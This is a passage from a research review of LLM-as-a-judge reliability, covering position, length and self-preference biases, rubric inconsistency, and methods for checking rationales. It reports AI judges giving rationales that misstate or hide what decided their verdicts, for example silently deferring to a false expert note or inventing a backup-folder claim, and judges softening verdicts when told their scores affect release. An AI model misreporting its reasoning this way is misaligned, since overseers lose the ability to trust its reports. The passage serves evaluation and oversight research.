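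The judges became slightly more lenient when warned about the consequences of their scores, by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. On the main safety benchmark, the largest drop in unsafe verdicts was for subtly harmful responses. The reasoning judge called 33.1% of these unsafe without a warning and 23.3% when warned that high scores would lead to release. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of its 4,560 reasoning texts.

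That zero is weak evidence. If the warning changed about 3% of the verdicts, nearly all of the texts had no such effect to mention. The judge's answers also varied at random from run to run, and on the second safety benchmark it became stricter in seven of twelve comparisons. The search may have failed, since it found no matches even though its keywords included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful content.

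Other reasoning texts do show what influenced the verdict. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) told judges, falsely, that most people favoured a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 began with its own assessment, noted the conflict with the supposed majority and gradually changed its standards to fit. A reader of the whole text could see the majority's influence, even though the model presented its conclusion as independent. Reasoning may also reduce such influences, leaving less to misreport. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges kept to their verdicts more consistently under irrelevant cues when they reasoned first, but this doesn't show how accurately they explained the verdicts that did change.

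The strongest judges in these tests could also check an agent's work themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave judges the full record of the work and tools to inspect the results, for instance by querying a database. The researchers first recorded each judge's usual verdict, then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Each verdict was the majority of three runs. The note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's initially correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

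Some explanations clearly show the note's influence. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge checked the database, found that the work seemed to be done, and failed the agent anyway, writing that "I defer to the expert's judgment". The explanation accurately reports what decided the verdict, although the verdict is wrong.

In another case, an agent had to compile facts about films with links to its sources. For one web page, it gave the name and a footnote but no link. Without the note, the judge accepted the footnote and passed the answer in all three runs. With the note, it failed the answer in all three, objecting that the agent "merely describes the page without linking it". The judge found the same facts and described them correctly with and without the note. The reasons quoted in the paper don't mention the expert.

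The note could also lead to a misreport. One agent had sorted nine files into the right folders. The judge confirmed this, then claimed that the agent had probably worked on a backup copy instead of the real folder. The judge's own check had shown that the supposed backup was the folder it was meant to assess.

Brown and colleagues used three models to sort a sample of the wrongly overturned verdicts by cause. In 75% of Opus's cases and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. This category includes both open deference and cases like the missing link, and Brown and colleagues don't count how many explanations acknowledged the note. Opus 4.7 was one of the three sorting models, so it helped classify its own mistakes.

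Following the note can be reasonable, as it can with the expert labels in *The Silent Judge*. When a judge's first verdict was wrong, the opposing note was right and often led the judge to correct itself. Sonnet made 81 such corrections and 78 new mistakes. An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5% on average, but also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

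### Can a rationale be useful if it didn't cause the verdict?

What decided a judge's verdict may not matter to someone who wants to revise a response, because a true and important criticism is enough for that. A criticism is true or false whatever led the judge to make it, just as a mathematical proof is valid however its author came to believe the theorem. CriticGPT's comments, for example, helped reviewers find bugs even though there was no verdict for them to explain.

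The reply works for individual statements, and would catch the false claim about the backup folder. It works less well for the verdict, because a judge can defend opposite verdicts with true statements. In the case of the missing link, a reader who checked the two explanations would find that both described the answer correctly, but would not learn that the verdict depended on the note.

Requiring the judge to cite evidence doesn't solve this problem. Brown and colleagues had Sonnet list each task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each one before it could pass the work. Harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%. The judge usually had the evidence already, and the note changed how the judge interpreted it.

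What caused a verdict also matters to anyone who wants to predict or repair a judge. If GPT-4o's explanation cites clarity as the reason for preferring an answer when the date decided the verdict, a developer who makes the next answer clearer may gain nothing. An auditor who searches the explanations for signs of bias will find none and may wrongly conclude that the judge is fair.

A developer can test a judge's stated reason by changing the feature it names. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a model to rewrite a response so that the feature is no longer clearly present, while keeping as much of the rest as possible. If a judge says it chose an answer for its clear examples, but still prefers it by the same margin after they are removed, the examples probably weren't the reason. If the preference disappears, the explanation gains support, but only to the extent that the rewrite left everything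 else unchanged. Removing examples also shortens the answer, so the preference could disappear because the judge favors long answers.

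## Which errors occur even when the response is described correctly?

A judge that favours long answers can describe both responses accurately and still choose the wrong one. Experiments that change only how the responses are presented, such as the label swaps, also help to separate such errors from misreading. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that answer A in the invented example has no dates. If the belief comes from A's text, the judge should still hold it, and still prefer B, when the answers trade places. If the judge switches to A, the verdict depended on the order. The test isn't perfect, because a judge might read an answer less carefully in one place than in the other.

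### Position

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Four models wrote the summaries. When the judges had to name a winner, reversing the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The two verdicts can't both be right, so researchers can detect the error without human labels.

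These judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. When DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the first summary 52 times as often as the second with the article at the top of the prompt, and the second 3.6 times as often as the first with the article at the bottom. Other judges strongly favour one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used another set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs, and it chose the second on 794 of them.

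The pairs whose verdicts reversed when the order was swapped were barely more alike than the others. Nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when a judge can't find a clear difference in quality. They therefore let the judge call a tie and had it reflect before judging each criterion, which together cut disagreements between the two orders by 44–65%. A tie in both orders counts as agreement, so part of the improvement comes from judges declining to choose. A tie is the right verdict for two equally good summaries, but it doesn't help a developer who needs a winner.

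Order also matters when a judge scores responses against a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced mix of orders. The top-ranked response changed on 21–38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure. The paper recommends shuffling the order, though it found that removing the position effect did not necessarily bring scores closer to human ratings.

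### Length and polish

In the same set of summaries, the longer one won 74% of decided comparisons. This alone doesn't prove a bias, because a longer summary can contain more information. Zarei and colleagues therefore had a program count the words in each draft and return the draft to its author until it was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary then won 57% of the time. Matching lengths is a good remedy for a developer who controls how the responses are written, but not for one who must compare existing responses.

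In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found much less length bias. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and their measure of the bias stayed below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias needs less attention than it used to, at least with ordinary pairwise prompts.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* pairs a correct answer with a version containing one planted error, so the right verdict is known. In separate tests, the researchers padded the flawed answer to about twice its length without removing the error, rewrote both answers in a more formal style, or reversed their order. The table shows how often each change altered the verdict, and how often the judge was right in both orders.

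| Judge | Flawed answer padded | Both answers polished | Order reversed | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 5% | 6% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 2% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 5% | 8% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 5% | 13% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 3% | 17% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 9% | 19% | 61% |

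GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.010 for length bias on MT-Bench, but padding changed two in five of its verdicts here, so a small effect on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee a small effect when the longer answer is wrong. Because padding surrounds the error with more text, the judge may sometimes have missed the error rather than rewarded the length.

The effect of polish looks small, but the researchers polished both answers, so they tested only whether the verdict changes when both answers change style. They did not test whether a judge would prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one.

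The last column counts a judge as correct only if it is right in both orders, because a judge can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 81% of pairs, but on 20% it chose the flawed answer both times. For padding and polish, the paper likewise requires the judge to be right both before and after the change.

### Omitted qualifications

The planted errors in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* are of four kinds:

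- **Invented fact:** the answer includes a plausible but unsupported claim, such as a made-up statistic.
- **Reversed logic:** the answer turns one relationship around, for instance by swapping cause and effect.
- **Overclaim:** the answer drops its hedging and states a qualified claim as absolute.
- **Omission:** the answer leaves out an essential condition, such as a legal exception or a medical contraindication.

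GPT-4o wrote 523 flawed answers of each kind, to questions on medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Of the seven judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, with 97% of its verdicts right, but the least accurate on omissions, at 86%. GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate overall, at 71%, but got 95% of the omissions right. With 523 pairs, the nine-point gap on omissions is unlikely to be due to chance.

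One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that deleting a condition shortens an answer. A judge biased toward longer answers would then often pick the complete one without detecting what the other lacked. GPT-4o-mini was the judge most affected by padding.

Most judges did so well on the full set that the researchers also made a harder set of 139 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to each correct answer and one or two true statements to each flawed one. The researchers did not select these pairs based on the judges' errors. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with 95% intervals for omissions.

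| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Omissions | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% (23–52) | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% (23–53) | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% (22–53) | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% (18–48) | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% (42–72) | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% (23–52) | 51.1% |
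| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% (38–65) | 38.8% |

The omission scores are averages over the two orders, so guessing would give 50%. Sonnet, again the best judge overall, scored 36.7%, so it usually preferred the answer that left out the condition. The set has only 30 omissions, too few to rank the judges, but none of the seven did clearly better than guessing.

These scores can't show whether a judge overlooked the missing condition or noticed it and gave it little weight. Some of the wrong verdicts may be defensible, since the complete answer also had a flaw and the incomplete one offered extra facts. The judges' rationales could help to tell these cases apart, but the researchers assessed them only for correct verdicts.

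For that assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 100 rationales per judge from the full set and accepted 622 of the 700 as identifying the planted error. A person reviewed all 78 rejections and upheld 68, so about 10% of these correct verdicts lacked the right reason. The reviewer could see Claude's labels, which may have encouraged agreement. The rate is well below the 26–44% measured against human critiques on HelpSteer3, but most of the pairs with planted errors were easy.

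On 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the results were less certain because few rationales were available for each judge.

| Judge | Right verdicts whose rationale identified the error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 75–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 57–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 50–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 25–100% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 33–100% |
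| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 23–77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 11–78% |

GPT-4o-mini's 75% overstates its performance because it covers only the pairs on which its verdict was right, and there were few of these. It had both the right verdict and the right reason on about 20% of all pairs (75% multiplied by its accuracy), compared with 77% for Sonnet.

The paper recommends choosing a judge by its scores on the errors that matter most in a given job, so a legal reviewer would look at the omission scores first. It doesn't test whether this improves results. The scores also depend on the source of the planted errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers to 200 of the questions, the judges' scores on invented facts fell by 22 to 40 points, although GPT-4o had rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones.

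### The judge's own answers

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to isolate. The judge may favour its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge repeats a mistake it made when writing it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for both. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than its rival, then replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. Self-preference is the difference

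p(own bad answer) − p(another model's bad answer),

where p is the probability that the judge picks that answer over the better one. On a reading-comprehension test, Qwen2.5 7B picked its own wrong answers 30% of the time. It picked other models' wrong answers even more often, so the difference was −6.5 points.

Across repeats of four earlier experiments, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges still favoured their own responses. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had a surplus of 23 points on a set of open-ended requests. Most of the models tested are now old.

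*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compared how each judge ranked its own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Judges ranked their own answers more favourably, even when the authors' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding them is a poor remedy. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, so a sibling model is no substitute for an outside judge. But this comparison doesn't rule out mistakes shared between writing and judging. A model that has learned a false medical claim will write it in its own answers and approve of it in any answer.

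Familiar style is another possible cause of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared outputs that the judges found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable, self-preference (where 1 means none) was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on HealthBench. On programming tasks it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognised as their own. Self-preference may disappear without such familiar text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found none in blind judging when models made selections instead of writing, although labels alone shifted the scores.

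### Agreement by chance and repeated runs

Developers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with people, but a judge with no skill can score as well on this measure as one with some. Suppose people accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. A second judge rejects five of the ten bad answers and, by mistake, five good ones. It agrees with people on 85 good answers and five bad ones, which is also 90%.

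Cohen's kappa separates the two judges by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by accepting answers at random at their usual rates. For the first judge, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ is 0. For the second, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement and kappa for their 21 judges on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, where each pair has a known better response, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels 83% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% and 0.90. Correcting for chance agreement therefore made the gap between the two judges much larger.

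The gap looks larger on MT-Bench, where the judges' agreement was 79–85% and their kappas were 0.38–0.51. Chance can't explain all of it, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figures leave out and kappa apparently includes.

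The choice of benchmark also affects how judges compare. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46), but on JudgeBench, which has objectively right answers, they had 0.31 and 0.61.

Repeating a run is another common check that can mislead. A judge that always picks the first response gives the same verdicts on every run, but reversing the order of the responses changes all of them. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run, but reversing the order changed its verdict on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and changed 12% and 22% of its verdicts.

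The opposite problem is random variation. MiniMax M2.7 had a repeatability of 0.888 and changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed, but some of those verdicts would have changed even in the same order. Running each order several times separates the effect of order from random variation. The strongest judges had little of either problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 4% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench when the order was reversed. The researchers had switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so results in normal use may differ.

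Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, judging every pair in both orders, repeating each judgement at least three times, and using two different kinds of benchmark. These checks expose errors, but the paper doesn't measure how much they improve verdicts.

### Harmless edits

A judge should also keep its verdict when an edit doesn't change the meaning of a response. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that tests this. The tool changes a response's blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter. It also submits unchanged duplicates. They used it to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays graded from 1 to 6 and on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave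 the expected verdict.

| Edit | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout (three versions) | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer | 43% | 77% | 65% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout do more harm than paraphrasing. The first row weakens that conclusion. Judges gave the expected grade to only 38% of the unchanged essays, so layout can't explain the similar scores on the edited ones. On HarmBench, layout changes did lower scores, to 7 to 18 points below those for the duplicates. On FORTRESS, they lowered scores by at most 11 points, while paraphrasing lowered them by 26. Each benchmark contributed only about ten original texts, so even these differences are tentative. The tool measures sensitivity but doesn't reduce it, and users should compare each edit with the duplicates. It can also plant violations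 in agent records.

### Scores that contradict choices

A judge can give response A a higher score than response B and then choose B when it compares them directly. Because the texts are the same both times, researchers can spot the conflict without human labels. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted such conflicts in judgments of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. They also looked for contradictions within groups of five responses, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

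Their remedy for the first problem uses the probabilities behind a score. Suppose a judge's most likely score for both responses is 4, but it gives A a 40% chance of a 5 and B a 40% chance of a 3. The usual method gives both a 4. TrustJudge takes the average weighted by probability,

S = Σ s × P(s),

which is 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. It also asks for scores on a 100-point scale, then converts them back.

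For direct comparisons, it adds each response's probability of winning across both orders. If the judge gives A a 0.55 probability of winning in one order and 0.20 in the other, the totals are 0.75 for A and 1.25 for B, so B wins. The standard method would count one win for each response, which is a tie. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

| Judge | Scores in conflict with choices | Groups of five with a contradiction | Right choices |
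|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Contradictions fell far more than accuracy rose, especially for the larger judges. Some of these contradictions were hardly errors, because the count includes pairs with equal scores and a clear winner. A five-point scale makes such pairs inevitable when one response is only slightly better. Weighted averages almost never tie, so they remove many of these cases.

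Most of the contradictions within groups also involved ties. The paper says a judge contradicts itself if it ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Those verdicts can be sensible if two small differences add up to a noticeable one. True cycles seem to be rare. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries for which the judge had named the same winners in both orders.

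The method needs the judge's probabilities for each possible score or choice, and many commercial providers don't reveal them.

### Verdicts that ignore the judge's own rubric

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from the marks it has just given. Four judges compared responses to the Arena-Hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. If a judge misread a response, the mistake could affect its marks, but the verdict should still follow from them. The researchers fitted the formula

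overall = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error,

where the fs are the five marks and the βs are the weights that best reproduce the judge's verdicts. They also tried a version with squares and products of the marks, which fitted slightly better. The table shows how much of the variation in the verdicts it left unexplained.

| Judge | Variation unexplained by its own marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
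| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues treat the unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric. Some of it may be legitimate, because the judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question. A judge that puts correctness first in mathematics and style first in poetry would be following instructions, but a formula with fixed weights would fit its scores poorly. This is unlikely to account for 90% of the variation.

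Marks for different criteria were also closely correlated, with most pairs above 0.93, even though a more complete response should often be less concise. Better responses may be better in several ways at once, but the judges may also have formed a general impression of each response and given it similar marks on every criterion.

A judge's score can also contradict its written reasoning. Dev and colleagues saw this so often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged agent records that they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the problem.

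Feuer and colleagues recommend narrower criteria and checks for overlap between them, but don't measure the effect. A simpler fix for the verdict is to calculate it from the marks, as *RUBRIC-ARROW* does with its weighted average. This keeps the verdict consistent with the marks but doesn't correct any marks that are wrong.

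## How can a misreport be detected?

A misreport is the easiest of the four failures to check, because the check requires only the judged material, not knowledge of the right verdict or of what caused the judge's choice. Checking a rationale one claim at a time works better than asking whether the whole rationale sounds right, since the rationales in *PRIMEAPE* usually fitted their wrong verdicts.

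### Checking one claim at a time

A full check has five steps. Systems that check legal quotations, chess commentary and agents' records each use some of them.

1. Split the rationale into single claims and set aside matters of taste.
2. Have the judge name the response that each claim is about and copy out the exact words that support it.
3. Search that response for the quotation.
4. Decide whether the quoted words, read in context, support the claim. If the claim gives a number, count.
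5. If the claim says that something is absent, search the whole response, because no quotation can prove an absence.

Suppose a judge compares the two invented answers about the causes of an event. Answer A dates all three causes, is 60 words long and ends with the note "(48 words)". Answer B leaves out the third date. The judge writes: "A gives no dates, while B dates all three causes. A calls the last cause 'decisive' and keeps to the limit with 48 words. B reads better, so B."

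| Claim | Quotation from the judge | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "A gives no dates." | None | A search of A finds three dates, so the claim is false. |
| "B dates all three causes." | Three dated phrases | Two are in B. The third is in A, so the judge credited it to the wrong response. |
| "A calls the last cause 'decisive'." | "decisive" | The word isn't in A. |
| "A keeps to the limit with 48 words." | "(48 words)" | The quotation is in A, but a count gives 60 words. |
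| "B reads better." | None | This is a matter of taste. |

A program that only matched quotations would have approved the claim about 48 words.

Splitting a statement into separate claims can lose the connection between them. If the judge had written "A is too long because it gives dates", both halves would be true, but the "because" would be false. Phrases such as "in 1789" take up two words each, and without them A would still be too long, at 54 words.

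A judge asked for quotations selects them itself, so it can copy one sentence accurately and ignore the next sentence, which qualifies it. Kumar and colleagues' citation rule, for example, prevented only a small share of false alarms.

Faulty software for matching quotations can make real text look invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers could not be traced. A re-audit found that the apparent fabrications came from the software that read the papers. The software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them, dropped spaces from titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references. The paper now withdraws the 17% figure and recommends checking a sample of positive findings by hand.

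*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives rules to a model that checks quotations from court opinions. The model should search for a short, distinctive phrase and leave out words in square brackets. The search skips page markers, so a quotation that runs over a page break still matches. The citation fails if the words appear on a different page from the one cited. The same strictness suits checks of which response a judge is quoting, because words found only in response A can't support a claim about response B.

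In an agent's record, it also matters who produced the quoted words. *Hearsay* (2026) grades each citation by where the quotation appears in the record and ignores the label the examining model gave it. Tool output can confirm that something happened, but an agent's message confirms only that the agent said so. In one record, a tool reported that a test file was unchanged, and the agent restated this as "All checks pass". A judge that quoted the agent would match the record exactly but have no evidence that any check had passed. Grading citations by their source would also have caught the search-filter error that Lù and colleagues described.

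Checking whether a passage supports a claim is the hardest part to automate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic check for whether cited works exist agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not assess whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers added an LLM judge with web search, which re-examined 31,980 citations that the automatic check had called fabricated or unverifiable. The judge did not re-examine the citations that the check had accepted, so any that were wrongly accepted would have remained.

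A judge's claim that a response lacks something is easier to disprove than to confirm. A single date in response A disproves "A gives no dates". Confirming such a claim requires reading the whole response, because a search for digits can miss "the year the war ended", and no simple search can establish that a response lacks an explanation.

Even a perfect check covers only what the judge wrote. If the judge had written just "B reads better, so B", there would be no factual claims to test, and the check would reveal neither A's excess length nor B's missing date. If the check finds no errors, the judge may still have reached its verdict for reasons it didn't state.

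### Citations in Petri

Anthropic's auditing tool Petri asks its judge for evidence from the transcript. According to Petri's documentation page *Scorer*, the original version returns a summary, a justification, a list of quotations and a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of behaviour. Each quotation comes with a description of what it shows. A program could search the transcript for the exact words quoted.

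The order of the judge's work is less well documented. According to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, the judge first extracts important passages and then bases its analysis on them, which substantially reduces hallucinated details. The article gives no figure, and neither Anthropic's announcement of Petri nor its *Petri 2.0* mentions the two stages or a test of their effect. Petri's *Scorers* documentation page says that the judge reads transcripts in XML, which marks where each part begins and ends, to make citation extraction more reliable, but it gives no measurement either. Extracting passages first plausibly helps, since a judge that has just copied a passage is less likely to misremember it, but HackerNoon's second-hand claim is weak evidence that it does.

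With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the judge now reads numbered messages so that it can cite specific evidence. A reader can use a number such as M3 to find the message cited, but the number is a weaker safeguard than a quotation, because message M3 exists whether or not it contains what the judge claims.

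Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* says that the judge justifies only scores above 1. If the judge overlooks a lie and scores deception 1, the reader has no citation to follow. The guide suggests checking the cited messages when a score looks wrong, but this would miss a false statement by the judge that makes a score look right. Checking a random sample of transcripts, including some with low scores, would cover both cases.

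For the results in *Petri 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript. If two of them contradict each other about what happened, at least one is wrong, so contradictions are an easy way to choose which transcripts to read first. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models can make the same mistake.

### Testing the checker with planted faults

People can't read every rationale, so a second model often has to check whether a passage supports a claim. That model can also be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' test, models graded whole critiques poorly when they had no human critique for comparison. Researchers can test a checking model by planting known faults, but the simplest way to score this test is misleading.

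In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always handles refunds correctly. A program then altered one step of a correct run, for instance by skipping the check that the customer was eligible. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, and the judges saw them alongside 100 correct runs. Four of the six types left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged.

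One judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was given only the customer's request and the final reply, where those four types of fault were not visible. It was also told that unseen steps were not evidence of a failure. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. Taken alone, this share, the judge's recall, looks like moderate skill.

The judge had flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often. In all 151 pairs where the reply was unchanged and the judge had assessed both runs, it gave the same verdict, the same confidence and the same rationale. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

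Δ = [(f₁ − c₁) + … + (f_N − c_N)] / N,

where fᵢ is 1 if the judge flags faulty run i and 0 if it doesn't, cᵢ is the same for the clean original, and N is the number of pairs. This paired discrimination is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no clean one. It is 0 for a judge that flags both equally often. For the four invisible types of fault, it was exactly 0.

Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step. The model then flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs, for a Δ of 1. The table shows the results for all six types.

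| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking each step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three such checks | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama would rank as the best judge on recall alone, but it also flagged every clean run. Taking the majority of three judgements tripled the work without improving the result.

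Subtracting the second column from the first can overstate how well a judge detects a fault. For the reply-only judge it gives 0.28, compared with the paired figure of 0.16. This judge flagged from 0% to 76% of clean runs, depending on the kind of refund case, so a fault that occurs mostly in the cases it tends to flag would look easy to detect. The paired figure avoids this by comparing each fault with its own original.

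Most of the improvement came from showing the model the steps. When Mohammadi showed it every step but asked only about the reply, Δ for the four types was 0.69. Adding an instruction to check each step raised Δ to 1.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at checking what the agent wrote. One type of fault added an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The judge flagged one of these sentences every time, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Checks on rationales may have the same weakness, because the false statement is also in the prose. A simple rule-based program caught every fault of four other types with no false alarms, but it missed all the invented promises because it didn't read the reply.

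The support desk is a simple setting and both models are small and old, so the scoring method can be applied to other settings more safely than the percentages can. To test a rationale checker, a developer could change a true statement such as "A gives three dates" to "A gives two dates" and submit both versions. A checker that rejects the false version but also rejects the true one hasn't detected the error.

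### Faults in research records and conversations

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) uses a harder setting, with records from research agents that search for information over many steps and write long reports. A model altered one step or passage in each record, producing 140 errors in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports. Two people checked that each altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86.

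Judges scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if they gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows how often six of the 14 judges did so.

| Judge | Reasoning | Use of tools | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
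| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest score in any of the three columns was 54.5%. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures shouldn't be compared with a coin toss. Qwen probably scored 0% on reasoning because it gave both versions the same score almost every time. Some judges may have detected an error but rated it too minor to lower the score, so we can't tell from the results how many errors they missed.

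The study found that judges were especially poor at verifying evidence, and that assessing individual steps or passages worked better than scoring a whole record at once. Mohammadi's results are consistent with this, but the much lower scores here suggest that checking each step does not guarantee success when the material is open-ended.

A judge can also pass a test with planted faults by luck. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving credit for a test item only if the judge gets three answers right. Each item has two conversations about the same document, one of which contains a single flaw in one turn. The judge must pick the better conversation, identify the flawed turn and classify the flaw as one of seven types, such as a fabricated answer or a forgotten instruction.

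If the conversation has six turns, a blind guess has a 1 in 84 chance of getting all three answers right (1/2 × 1/6 × 1/7). The extra answers also need no second model to grade them. They showed that weaker judges tended to put most flaws in the same category. But a judge can name the right turn and category and still describe the flaw falsely, so this test can only supplement a check of individual statements.

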